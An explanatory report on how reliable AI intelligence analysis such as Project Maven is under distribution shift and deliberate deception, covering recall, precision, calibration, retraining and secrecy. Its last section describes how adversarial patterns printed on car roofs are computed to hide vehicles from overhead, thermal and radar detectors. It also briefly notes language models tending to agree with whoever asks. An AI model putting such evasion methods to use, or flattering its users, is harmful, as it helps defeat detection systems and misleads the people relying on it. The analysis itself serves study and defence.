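# How reliable AI intelligence analysis is in war when conditions are new or an enemy is trying to fool it

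## How AI is used in military intelligence analysis, and what reliable means

Military intelligence analysis turns observations, such as satellite photographs, drone video, intercepted radio traffic and written reports, into judgements a commander can act on. Armed forces now use AI analysis systems for part of this work. These systems use machine learning to detect, classify, combine or summarise intelligence for a human user. They influence which images an analyst opens and which vehicles appear on a commander's map, so their mistakes can affect decisions about using force even when a person makes those decisions.

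Militaries use AI for intelligence analysis mainly because they collect more data than people can review. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. US drones over Iraq and Afghanistan sometimes filmed around the clock without anyone ever looking at the footage. The alternative to an imperfect AI system is therefore often no analysis at all, which matters when judging a system with high error rates.

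The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main software platform for AI-assisted intelligence and targeting. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to find objects in drone video. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) dates the programme's start to April 2017, when Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, approved it. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, ran it until late 2021. Google was an early partner but chose not to renew its contract after its employees protested in 2018, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, went on to build the platform. Project Maven includes the models that recognise objects, while the Maven Smart System shows users what those models found alongside other military intelligence, so an error rate for one of the models is not an error rate for the whole platform.

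All US combatant commands now use the Maven Smart System, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). A Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) said it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, after the start of Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. Another official credited the system with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. These figures measure use and speed, but not how many identifications were correct.

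### From sensor to commander

In a hypothetical case, a satellite photographs a truck beside a road in a country at war, and the truck may be carrying a missile launcher.

The image goes first to a detector, a model that marks objects of given kinds in an image or video and gives each a confidence score. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, developers train Maven's detectors on millions of labelled images. On the user's screen, a yellow box marks a possible target, and a blue outline marks friendly forces or a place that the military must not strike. For the truck, the detector outputs a position, a label and a confidence score. Someone also has to choose the minimum score for a box to appear. Lowering it catches more launchers but also flags more harmless lorries.

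The platform then sets the detection beside other sources, such as a radar image of the same road, a radio intercept from nearby and an older report about the unit in the area. At US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, the system drew on 179 data sources in 2024, a figure that CSIS takes from a book on Project Maven by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. Pentagon budget papers now refer to "thousands of discrete data streams", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027*. Neither count comes with a definition of a source or a stream, so comparing them does not show how fast the system has grown. It is more plausible that the system has made analysts' work more convenient. Cukor has said that they once spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it.

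The next tool is the language model, software trained on very large amounts of text that can answer questions and write summaries. It does a different job from detectors, which belong to the branch of AI called computer vision. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), a podcast interview about her book, Manson explains that language models speed up the steps between a detection and a decision, but don't find the targets in imagery. A former technical head of Maven told her that they can also pick out patterns over time from thousands of detections and help analysts interpret what an enemy intends. In the invented case, the model might write that the truck is probably a launcher, that a similar vehicle left a depot three nights earlier, and that the movement fits preparations for a strike.

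Errors in a summary are harder to catch than errors in detection. If a detector puts a box around a milk tanker, an analyst can look at the picture. If a summary turns "possibly a launcher" into "a launcher", or leaves out the one report that points the other way, the analyst can notice only by going back to the sources, which is the work the summary was meant to save. Manson mentions that language models are also known for inventing content and for tending to agree with the person asking. Which errors occur depends partly on the model. The platform has so far relied on Anthropic's Claude, but in 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon ordered its suppliers to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged the order in court. Experience with Claude will be only a rough guide to the mistakes a replacement makes.

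*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study based on interviews and a visit to a military exercise, describes how the platform highlights images for analysts to review. It then passes the work to the people who choose targets, to the units that fire, and back to analysts who assess the damage. In those exercises, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used roughly 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. Army leaders hoped to reach a thousand decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people split these equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision, and less if two people had to review every case.

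Language models add to the pressure. GZERO Media (2026) reports Manson's figures of around 1,000 targets a day before the military added such models and 5,000 a day afterwards, and her warning that the ability to cross-check is shrinking as the pace rises. Another danger is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Some intelligence products may get no human check at all. In March 2026 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles imagery for the US government, said that by June Maven would begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence, with no human involvement. His remark, in the Tom's Hardware article reposted by SoylentNews, describes a plan and does not establish that the agency went ahead.

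In the last step, a commander decides. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published Probasco's study, classes Maven as a decision support system, meaning software that uses AI tools to take in, generate, share and act on information. A 2026 CSET report quotes a statement by Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Even if that is true, the system may still be unreliable, because the commander chooses among the objects that the earlier steps put on the map, and these don't include a launcher that the detector missed.

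### Recall, precision and calibration

Recall is the share of real targets that the system finds, and precision is the share of its alerts that are correct. Treating the two as one quality called accuracy, as people often do, can be misleading.

If 100 of the 20,000 vehicles in a region are missile launchers, a detector with a recall of 90 percent finds 90 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 19,900 vehicles, it raises 199 false alerts. Of its 289 alerts, 90 are then correct, a precision of 31 percent. In a different season or another country, its recall could drop to 40 percent and its false-alarm rate could rise to 3 percent.

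| | Familiar conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 40% |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 3% |
| Launchers found | 90 | 40 |
| Launchers missed | 10 | 60 |
| False alerts | 199 | 597 |
| Precision | 31% | 6% |
| Share of all vehicles classified correctly | 99% | 97% |

A press release could quote the figure in the last row, which hardly changes while the detector goes from useful to nearly useless. A program that never raised an alert would score 99.5 percent on the same measure. An analyst examines about three alerts for every launcher found in familiar conditions, and about sixteen in changed conditions. Given time, careful review can throw out the 597 false alerts, but it can't find the 60 launchers that produced no alert. A human check on alerts therefore improves precision but doesn't change recall.

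Precision is low even in the good case because launchers are rare. If p is the share of targets among all objects, R the recall and F the false-alarm rate, then

precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F).

When p is 0.5 percent, harmless vehicles so outnumber launchers that they produce more of the alerts, even though the detector wrongly flags only one harmless vehicle in a hundred. If the developer tests the same detector on images in which half the vehicles are launchers, a convenient way to collect enough examples, recall and false-alarm rate stay the same, but precision rises from 31 to 99 percent. Both figures are correct for the vehicles they describe, so a precision figure means little unless one knows how common the targets were in the test.

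A second source can remove many of the false alerts. Suppose a radar system confirms 80 percent of the launchers and wrongly confirms 5 percent of harmless vehicles. If the military acts only when both systems agree, 72 true alerts and about 10 false ones remain. Precision rises to 88 percent, but the military misses 18 more launchers. This depends on the radar making its mistakes independently of the camera. If the 199 false alerts come from fuel lorries with a long cylinder on the back, which also look like launchers on radar, the radar may confirm all of them, and precision falls to 27 percent, slightly worse than with the camera alone. Combining 179 sources therefore helps to the extent that they fail for different reasons.

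Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. Among alerts with a confidence score of 0.9, for example, about nine in ten should be correct. In the familiar conditions above, a well-calibrated detector's alerts would have an average score of 0.31. If that average stayed the same after conditions changed, users would expect about 200 of the 637 alerts to be launchers, but only 40 would be. Poor calibration can therefore do more harm than low precision alone. An analyst who knows that only one alert in sixteen is right can ask for a second look or not use the detector in those conditions, but one who relies on inflated scores has no reason to do either.

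A system is reliable in this sense only for a particular use. Its recall and precision must be good enough for the decision at hand, and its stated confidence must be about right. Both must stay that way, or users must find out in time when they don't.

### Weather and opponents

Recall and precision can deteriorate because the world has changed or because somebody has set out to make them deteriorate.

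Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it processes in use. Snow, different terrain or a new camera can cause it. Probasco reports that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps noticed one algorithm doing worse as the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve it across different conditions. The corps and its contractors ran development in 90-day cycles timed to fit military exercises, which gave them regular chances to make such repairs. Users can see a fall in precision, because wrong boxes pile up on the screen, but they can detect a fall in recall only if somebody searches the images without the detector or learns afterwards what was there.

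A countermeasure is anything an opponent does on purpose to make the analysis wrong or useless. Developers can prepare a detector for snow by collecting snowy images, measuring the error rate, and retraining, and they can expect the new rate to hold for similar snow. But an opponent adapts to the detector, so the measured rate is much weaker evidence of how well it will work later.

To see why, suppose the launcher detector finds every launcher in the open and none under trees, and a tenth of the launchers in the test images are under trees. Its recall on the test is 90 percent. If an enemy works out the pattern and parks all its launchers in the woods, recall falls to zero, even though the model hasn't changed. The test measured average recall over the places where launchers happened to be, but the enemy put every launcher where the detector fails. If the developers retrain the model on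 wooded terrain, the enemy has a reason to look for another gap. It can do that without a stolen test report, by watching which of its vehicles survive.

The two causes overlap in practice. An army can move its launchers during a snowstorm because it expects detectors to perform less well, and a disguised vehicle is also unfamiliar input to the model. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. More varied training data and regular measurement help a lot with weather. To guard against an opponent, testers have to search for failures as the enemy would, at every step, because an opponent can alter the scene in front of the camera, plant false reports among the sources, or write text in the hope that a language model will read it.

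### What outsiders can know

Almost none of the figures needed to judge Maven's reliability are public. In December 2018 Lisa Hershman, then the Pentagon's acting chief management officer, exempted information about Project Maven's infrastructure, technology and programme from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law that lets anyone request government records. *Determination of the Chief Management Officer* (Hershman, 2018) lists what the exemption covers, including training data, algorithm test and evaluation, and performance metrics. The exemption therefore covers everything needed to fill in a table like the one above. Hershman's reason was that an adversary could use the information to identify the technology's capabilities and vulnerabilities.

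The example of the trees shows that this reason has some force, since a list of the terrain where a detector fails would help an enemy hide from it. It is a weaker reason for withholding everything. When the Pentagon refused to release any of about 5,000 pages on Google's part in the project, Steven Aftergood, a specialist on government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, told The Intercept (2019) he doubted that all of them had to be withheld. In *Biddle v. Department of Defense* (2024), Judge Timothy Kelly of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found the Pentagon's justification inadequate. The Pentagon had relied on a statute that protects information about critical infrastructure, but Kelly objected that "an 'approach' is not usually considered 'infrastructure'" and that the department had not explained how disclosure would reveal vulnerabilities. He denied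 both sides' motions and allowed them to file again, so the order did not decide whether the Pentagon could withhold the pages, and it did not require their release.

Public budget records reveal little about how Project Maven is tested. Kraus notes that the Pentagon classifies the project's budget, though some spending on the platform is public. DefenseScoop found a request for more than $1.5 billion in fiscal 2027 to widen access to the Maven Smart System. The same papers say the wider command-and-control funding will, among other things, "establish rigorous testing and evaluation standards". That wording suggests that officials see work still to do on standards, but it does not show what testing takes place now. It has also become harder to find out who is in charge. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in November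 2026 Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who directs the Maven Smart System programme. The office responsible, recently renamed the Super Intelligence Office, had cut the leadership page of its website to two people.

Published accuracy figures tend to lack the details needed to interpret them. Kraus, summarising Manson's book, writes that Maven's early detections were "incorrect more than half the time". This most naturally means a precision below 50 percent, but the summary gives no test set, cut-off score or recall. The launcher detector, which found 90 of 100 launchers in good conditions, would also fit that description. The article reposted by SoylentNews attributes to CSIS research a 25 percent rate of "error propagation" in AI-assisted targeting "under variable conditions", but does not explain what the 25 percent is a share of. Claims in the system's favour also lack detail.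 CSIS concludes that the platform can speed up targeting decisions without loss of analytical rigour because users can validate the AI's labels in the interface. This shows that checking is possible, but CSIS offers no test results on how well people do it at speed.

The remaining evidence is mostly testimony. Manson conducted hundreds of interviews, and her book includes embarrassing episodes as well as successes, but Kraus suggests that her sources may sometimes have given her a curated view. Probasco's team watched the system in use and chose not to publish operational details. There are also fewer independent accounts than there seem to be. GZERO Media and CSIS both report the fivefold gain from language models, but both took it from Manson, so it counts as one account. Failures usually become public when something goes visibly wrong and journalists or official investigators look into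 it, or when researchers openly test attacks on a comparable civilian model. These cases can show that a kind of failure happens and how it comes about, but not how often, because outsiders do not know how many unreported successes or unnoticed errors there are for each known failure.

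## Project Maven's detectors in snow, jungle and other unfamiliar terrain

Most public evidence on how Project Maven's detectors performed in new places comes from Katrina Manson's book and her interviews about it. She says performance fell steeply when the US military used its models in another country or season, and that a quick fix in Ukraine partly restored it. Few of the figures are defined, and nearly all come from her sources.

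### From Somalia to Ukraine

The team first ran its detectors on drone video in Somalia in late 2017. It chose Somalia partly because a failure there would upset fewer people, Manson explains in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026). The developers had started with models built for everyday photographs, which could pick out a bridal veil or the tiers of a wedding cake, she recalls in *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (Texas Public Radio, 2026). Over Somalia, these models labelled clouds as school buses.

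The software analysed each frame of video separately, so it might detect a man in one frame and miss him in the next, which made the box around him flicker. It also marked far too many objects, and the analysts soon stopped using it. The team sent someone with experience of drone analysis to work beside them and adjust the display. They had to decide, for example, whether to mark a person with an open box or a solid blob, which could hide a weapon on the person's shoulder. Later, during a live raid, a model detected someone hiding in bushes whom no analyst had noticed. More than half of the detections were still wrong, according to Kraus, but a detection like the one in the raid can be worth many false ones if analysts keep the software switched on.

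In Afghanistan in 2018, Maven's models mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings, though they improved. A book review, *The AI that transformed American warfare* (2026), describes a drone strike that US forces were about to launch when an analyst spotted a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to notice him. When the team ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. Manson's shorter account on the radio could suggest that the AI found him during the operation. If the review is right, the team ran this test afterwards, on a video already known to be difficult for a human. The test shows that the model could be much faster than an analyst, but it doesn't measure how often the model would miss a shepherd.

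The same review reports that models with a 70 percent success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Manson told the magazine The Wire China that the figure was "30 percent accuracy or lower". Neither account gives a date or defines success.

The drop is hard to interpret without knowing whether the figure is recall or precision. If it is recall, the models went from finding seven people in ten to finding three. If it is precision, the models may not have become worse, because precision would fall by the same amount if the ratio of targets to other objects dropped to a little under a fifth of its earlier level. Manson's remark that the models "couldn't recognize anything" in the Philippines makes a fall in recall more likely, but it doesn't show that the 30 percent figure measures recall.

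After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the 18th Airborne Corps, working from Germany, began using Maven to look for Russian forces. The models had trouble with tanks and with anything in snow, and detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 percent. Manson told The Wire China that the models also failed to tell intact tanks from those that had lost their turrets, so the corps could not use them to assess battle damage. An army that counts a wreck as a working tank may fire at it again and will overestimate the enemy's remaining forces.

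Even when a model labels a truck correctly, the commander can receive the wrong position for it. In an interview with the NPR programme Fresh Air (2026), Manson describes frequent eight-second delays in Ukraine because data crossed the Atlantic as many as four times. A truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour covers almost 90 metres in that time. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site, reports, citing her book, that the system's output in Ukraine was off by as much as 50 metres.

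### Sixty percent against eighty-four

The best-known comparison between Maven and human analysts comes from a Bloomberg article of February 2024. According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, Maven identified objects about 60 percent of the time in tests, while human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps did so 84 percent of the time. The summary also says that Maven's success rate drops outside deserts, which dominated its training data. The percentages seem to be recall, the share of the objects present that were found, but the summary doesn't mention false alerts, the kinds of object or the date of the tests.

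| Place and time | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Somalia, from late 2017 | More than half of detections wrong | Not stated; probably precision |
| Afghanistan, no date | 70% | "Success rate", undefined |
| Philippines, no date | 30% or lower | "Success rate" or "accuracy", undefined |
| Ukraine, early 2022 | 10–30% before retraining | "Detection scores", undefined |
| Ukraine, "long after" Maven's arrival | 10 wrong detections per square kilometre | False alerts by area |
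| Tests with the 18th Airborne Corps, no date | About 60%; human analysts 84% | Share of objects identified; closest to recall |

A detector with lower recall than a human analyst can still be useful because it can search far more footage. Before Maven, the military sometimes analysed as little as 4 percent of its drone video, Manson says in The Verge's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* (2026). If analysts find 84 percent of the objects in 4 percent of the footage, and objects are spread evenly, they find about 3 in every 100. A detector with a recall of 60 percent that runs on all the footage finds 60. The real gap is smaller, because analysts watch the footage they expect to matter most. An essay from the Modern War Institute (2026) at West Point likewise says that algorithms can exceed people at identifying objects at scale, "but not necessarily in accuracy".

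If a detector makes ten wrong detections per square kilometre, a search of an area 10 kilometres by 10 produces 1,000 false alerts. An analyst who spends 30 seconds on each needs more than eight hours to dismiss them.

Project Maven had trouble comparing its detectors with people because it lacked a human baseline, Manson told The Wire China. Some staff argued that a fair baseline was impossible because no person could search as much territory. That is a reasonable objection to a single score, but testers could still give people and models the same thousand images and count the misses and false alerts of each.

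### What a detector learns besides the object

The training software adjusts a detector to make its average error on the labelled images as small as possible. Written out, it looks for the settings θ that minimise

(1/n) Σ L(f_θ(x_i), y_i),

where x_i is one of the n training images, y_i is the label that a person gave it, f_θ(x_i) is the model's answer, and L is a penalty that grows with the error. The sum makes no distinction between a person and the ground behind the person. Any pattern that lowers the penalty on the training images is useful to the model, whether or not it has anything to do with people.

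A change of background alone can increase both misses and false alerts. Suppose a detector gives up to 6 points for a human shape and up to 4 for contrast with the ground, and marks a person at 7 or more. A man on pale desert ground gets 5 for shape and 4 for contrast, so the detector finds him. In front of dark jungle he gets 5 for shape but only 1 for contrast, so it misses him. A sunlit tree trunk there gets 3 for shape and 4 for contrast, so it is marked as a person. Real models combine a great many such cues, and their developers usually can't list them.

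Testing a detector on more desert images would not reveal that it relies on contrast, because contrast remains a good cue in the desert. Developers usually set aside some of their images for testing and train on the rest. If all the images come from the same drones over the same provinces in the same months, the test measures performance only for those conditions.

Viewing angle causes the same difficulty. In a 2020 report summarised by the technology site Fudzilla, the researcher and former Navy aviator Missy Cummings said that a model becomes brittle when its training data contain too many images from one vantage point and too few from other angles, distances or conditions. Developers of driverless cars can collect the missing images, but an armed force may have a great deal of overhead imagery and very little of any other kind, because nobody needed it before.

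Several conditions changed at once in Ukraine. The ground was white, and snow on a vehicle can hide edges that a model relies on. The targets were Russian tanks, unlike in Somalia or Afghanistan. Some had lost their turrets, which are a large part of a tank's recognizable shape. The published scores don't separate these causes, so they can't show how much of the drop in scores was due to snow alone. None of these changes depended on the Russians disguising their vehicles.

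Manson also mentions "algorithmic drift", the tendency of algorithms to become less accurate over time. A model that nobody retrains still gives the same answer to the same image years later, but its accuracy falls when the images change, for instance because an enemy buys new vehicles or the military fits a new camera. Anyone citing an old test result therefore needs to give its date and conditions, even when the software has stayed the same.

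### Confident and wrong

A US Air Force test showed that a detector's confidence scores can stay high even when its accuracy falls sharply. Defense One reported on the test in December 2021 in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, quoting Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official.

The Air Force trained an experimental target-recognition program on images of a single missile from an oblique angle, then tested it on finding several missiles from almost directly overhead, according to HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting*. The program was right about 25 percent of the time but reported 90 percent confidence. "It was confidently wrong," Simpson said, in a quotation Military Times repeats. This mismatch worried him more than the low accuracy.

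Accounts of the test differ. Defense One describes the missile as surface-to-surface, and HotHardware describes it as surface-to-air. Military Times places the result in "real conditions", whereas Defense One describes a test. The accounts omit the number of images and the exact meaning of 25 percent. Both the angle and the number of missiles changed, so the result does not show which change caused the poor performance, but it does show a very large calibration error.

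The way a model calculates confidence explains how this can happen. Many detectors turn an internal score s into a number between 0 and 1 with the formula

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

The formula converts a score of 2.2 into a confidence of 0.90. Developers can adjust it until nine in ten detections with that confidence are correct, but they do this using images like those they already have. A fuel tank seen from a new angle may match enough of the learned patterns to score 2.2. The formula still gives 0.90, because it contains no term for how unfamiliar the image is.

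The error grows when an analyst combines the detection with other intelligence. A confidence of 90 percent means odds of nine to one that the object is a missile. If the true rate is 25 percent, the correct odds are one to three, so the stated odds are 27 times too high. Suppose a reliable report then cuts the odds of a missile by a factor of nine. An analyst who trusts the detector will put the probability at 50 percent, when it should be below 4 percent, and may ask for another look or, if the target seems important enough, strike.

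Users also lose their simplest defence against false alerts, which is to hide detections below a certain confidence score. A cut-off of 0.8 does not remove wrong detections that score 0.9. The Air Force discovered the problem because it knew the right answers. A unit that moves a detector to a new country has no such answers to check against, and the scores may look the same as before.

### Retraining

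The best evidence in Maven's favour is how quickly its algorithms were retrained for Ukraine. The US military collected new satellite images of Russian equipment, including the long line of tanks on the road to Kyiv, and sent them to the companies that supplied the algorithms, among them Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The companies retrained the models overnight, Manson says in Bateman and Manson, and the detection scores began to recover. By May, Kraus writes, the 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing the Ukrainians "points of interest", the American term for possible targets. On some days it passed on 70 with Maven's help, and on the busiest day of 2022 it passed on 267.

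These results suggest that such models can be useful outside the desert. Within about three months of the invasion, a system that had failed in the snow was contributing to a steady supply of targets in a major war. But the count doesn't show how many of the 267 were correct or how many vehicles the models missed. It also measures the combined work of the models, other intelligence and the people who reviewed both. Users gave the Maven Smart System only middling grades. A senior commander gave it a C-plus in 2023, according to Fresh Air, and Brigadier General John Cogbill of the 18th Airborne Corps gave it a C in 2024, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics. Both grades are for the whole platform, not just the detection models.

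The models have probably improved since then. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took over the part of Maven that works with imagery in January 2023. NGA's web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists "improving the accuracy of our models to meet or exceed human" performance in detection, classification and tracking among the objectives it has helped commands with. It is unclear from this wording whether the models have reached that level or are meant to. The page gives no figures for this objective and doesn't mention terrain or season. Still, the agency has far more data than Maven's founders had, and the scores from 2022 and earlier are a poor guide to what its models can do now on familiar ground. An average score cannot show whether they also work better on unfamiliar ground.

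Retraining starts with images from the new conditions. People label the objects in them, the developers run the training, and somebody should test the new model on images it was not trained on before it goes to users. A single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *The AI that transformed American warfare*. At three minutes per image, labelling would take 500 hours, or ten hours for 50 people. One round of retraining "overnight" is believable with enough staff and computers. The weeks between the invasion and the regular flow of targets in May are a better guide to how long the whole repair took, though the slow network caused part of the delay.

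Image labelling has been a persistent weakness. Project Maven first used volunteers from the armed services, Manson told The Wire China, but their work was inconsistent, and some got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images. The team then tried a series of companies, with mixed results. NGA has since planned to spend more than $700 million on labelling. Bad labels do particular harm when a team hurriedly retrains a model for new conditions, because the model has few other images of those conditions to learn from.

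Developers can't retrain a detector without images of the new conditions, however much money they have. They were lucky with the Russian column near Kyiv, which gave them many vehicles of known types, in a known place and in the right weather. The failure was also obvious, because everyone could see tanks on the road with no boxes around them. Elsewhere a fall in recall can go unnoticed, and then nobody orders the retraining. Developers can photograph tanks in snow before a war, but large numbers of freshly destroyed tanks appear only after the fighting has begun.

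Retraining is therefore likely to come too late for the first days of a war, when the US military most wants the speed that AI offers. Manson makes this point about a possible conflict over Taiwan. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's first chief, put barely tested systems into active wars, arguing that only use in the field could improve them and teach soldiers to trust them, as Manson (2026), in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare [Book excerpt]* describes. Images from the war in Ukraine did repair the models, which supports his claim about improvement, but analysts in Somalia ignored a poor detector instead of learning to trust it. Repairs also help only later users, after a wrong detection may already have harmed people nearby.

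Developers can prepare more cheaply by using software to add weather to pictures they already have. *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (Mei, Lian and colleagues, 2023) ranked civilian detectors on aerial images with added fog, rain and snow. The same three models came first, second and third on the clean images and in each kind of weather, so a developer could have picked the best model for the simulated snow by testing only on clean images. The ranking alone doesn't show how much the snow reduced accuracy, and the models are several years old. Such a test is also milder than a move to Ukraine, because adding snow to a picture doesn't change the place, the camera angle or the vehicles.

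The alternative is to collect real images before a war. In 2023 the US military began a large effort to gather pictures of Chinese vessels and train detectors on them. When the team wanted to build a submarine detector, it found that the hard drives on the Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft were wiped after every mission. The Navy resisted at first but then supplied the recordings, and the team added hundreds of thousands of inputs from port cameras, buoys, warships and other sources.

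Officials showed General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a model that could recognise a Chinese destroyer, but accuracy "is not where anyone would want it to be", Manson told The Wire China. The military wants to run such models on small drone boats, some of which have only one camera, and a drop of sea spray on the lens can be enough to make the model lose the ship it is tracking. Retraining the model overnight on more pictures of destroyers won't solve that, though a boat with several lenses would be less vulnerable.

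## Printed patterns designed to hide vehicles from overhead detectors

Snow and jungle made Project Maven's detectors fail by accident, but an opponent can also cause failures deliberately. With a copy of a detector, or a similar model, an opponent can compute and print an adversarial pattern, which is designed to make that kind of model err. For example, a coloured sheet on a car roof can make a detector miss the car. In outdoor tests, researchers have hidden cars this way from drones up to about 100 metres away. It is much more doubtful that such a pattern could hide a military vehicle from a high-flying aircraft or a satellite.

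### How a pattern lowers a detector's score

A detector scores many overlapping boxes in each image. If even one box over a car scores above the cut-off, the car appears on the analyst's screen, so the attacker has to bring down the highest score:

P* = argmin_P E_{x,t} [ max_i s_i(x ⊕ t(P)) ].

P is the pattern, x is an image with the vehicle in it, and t is a random change in how the pattern looks, such as the effect of a more distant camera or dimmer light. The symbol ⊕ means inserting the changed pattern, t(P), into the image. The detector gives box i a score, s_i, and max_i takes the highest score. E averages these highest scores over many images and changes, and argmin_P selects the pattern with the lowest average, P*. Researchers usually also penalise colours that a printer can't reproduce.

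Developers train a detector by adjusting the model to reduce its errors on a fixed set of images. The attacker reverses this process, keeping the model fixed and adjusting the pattern to increase the model's errors. The attacker doesn't need to know whether the model relies on contrast, shadows or the shape of a windscreen, because the calculation exploits whatever cues the model uses.

Averaging matters because a camera never records the printed sheet exactly as it looked on the attacker's screen. Suppose one pattern cuts the score to 0.05 from directly overhead but leaves it at 0.85 from three other angles, an average of 0.65. Another cuts it to 0.30 from all four. With a cut-off of 0.5, the first pattern hides the car from one angle and the second from all of them. A pattern with a low average can still fail, since a drone circling the car may need only one good view.

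### Paper on car roofs

Early studies of overhead imagery only inserted patterns into existing pictures. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), Du, Chen and colleagues were among the first to print such patterns and film them from above. They attacked YOLOv3, an openly available detector they retrained on about 20,000 overhead images of cars. They knew everything about the model, which is the best case for an attacker.

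The team filmed a side street from a tenth floor, 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. One design was a 119 by 84 centimetre paper sheet for the car's roof. The other was three strips, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, laid on the ground around the car so a driver could park between them without altering the vehicle. The table gives the share of the detector's average score that remained with the pattern in place.

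| Car and pattern | Street, parked in sun | Street, parked in shade | Street, moving | Car park |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, roof sheet | 25% | 26% | 34% | 51% (sun) |
| White, roof sheet | 29% | 20% | 29% | 75% (sun) |
| Blue, roof sheet | – | – | – | 21% (shade) |
| Grey, strips | 43% | – | – | – |
| White, strips | 75% | – | – | – |

Without a pattern, a car typically scored about 0.9. In the street, the roof sheets lowered that to roughly 0.2 to 0.3, well below a cut-off of 0.5. The white car in the car park would still have scored about 0.67, so the detector would usually have found it. Du and colleagues report reductions of 25 to 85 percent, but the averages in their table give 25 to 80 percent.

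On the two cars filmed in both places, the roof sheet worked much less well from 60 metres than from 40. Distance is a likely reason, although the camera, surroundings and pattern also differed. Light made little difference for the grey car in the street, while the sheet on the white car worked somewhat better in shade. The blue car's result is hard to interpret because it was the only car in the shade in the car park, and its score was already lower without a pattern.

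The team used software to add rain, snow, fog and autumn colours to existing images rather than filming its patterns in rain or snow. On the street images, the roof pattern lowered scores by 71 percent on average without these effects and by 61.5 percent with them. Sheets of random colours lowered scores by 29 percent in the street and 51 percent in the car park, so covering part of a roof has some effect even without a specially designed pattern. The researchers tested the random sheets only on the computer, so it is unclear how much of the drop outdoors came from the computed design and how much from having paper on the roof.

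Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, repeated the computer tests but took their outdoor figures from the 2021 experiment, so theirs is not a second field test. The detector's mean average precision, which combines how many cars it finds with how many of its detections are correct, fell from 56 percent to 6 percent with a computed roof pattern and to 20 percent with a random one. They agree with the 2021 team that preparing a pattern for bad weather doesn't make it more effective. The detector's scores support this, but the mean average precision figures show the prepared patterns working better in every comparison.

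### Thermal cameras and radar

A team led by the Chinese Academy of Military Science ran a more demanding outdoor test. In *CDUPatch*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025) put a printed board 1.2 metres square on a car's roof and filmed it with drones carrying both ordinary and thermal cameras. A printed board can affect a thermal image because its colours absorb different amounts of sunlight and so warm unevenly. The car escaped detection by both kinds of camera from all sides, at distances from 10 metres up to somewhere between 90 and 100 metres, provided the board didn't face too far away from the camera.

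The outdoor results are mostly example pictures and effective ranges, so they measure the miss rate less precisely than the 2021 experiment does. On stored images, the pattern suppressed 57.5 to 74.6 percent of detections, depending on the detector and the image collection, while random patches suppressed 2 to 19 percent. This is good evidence that calculating the pattern matters. However, the thermal effect should fade at night, when thermal cameras are most useful, because there is no sunlight to warm the board.

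In *MEC-Patch*, Huang, Nie and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this dependence on temperature by combining materials that radiate different amounts of heat at the same temperature, but they report success only in simulation. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) reports a 92.59 percent success rate in physical trials with cold patches. Those trials used the patches to hide pedestrians, so the result may not apply to a tank with a hot engine.

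Evidence that radar recognition can be fooled is weaker still. Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from radar echoes and works at night and through cloud. In *SAIPAS*, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) calculated where to place metal reflectors around a vehicle so that a recognition model would mislabel it. In simulation, four reflectors fooled a model known to the attacker 69.1 percent of the time, but the team writes that nobody has physically demonstrated such an attack on radar.

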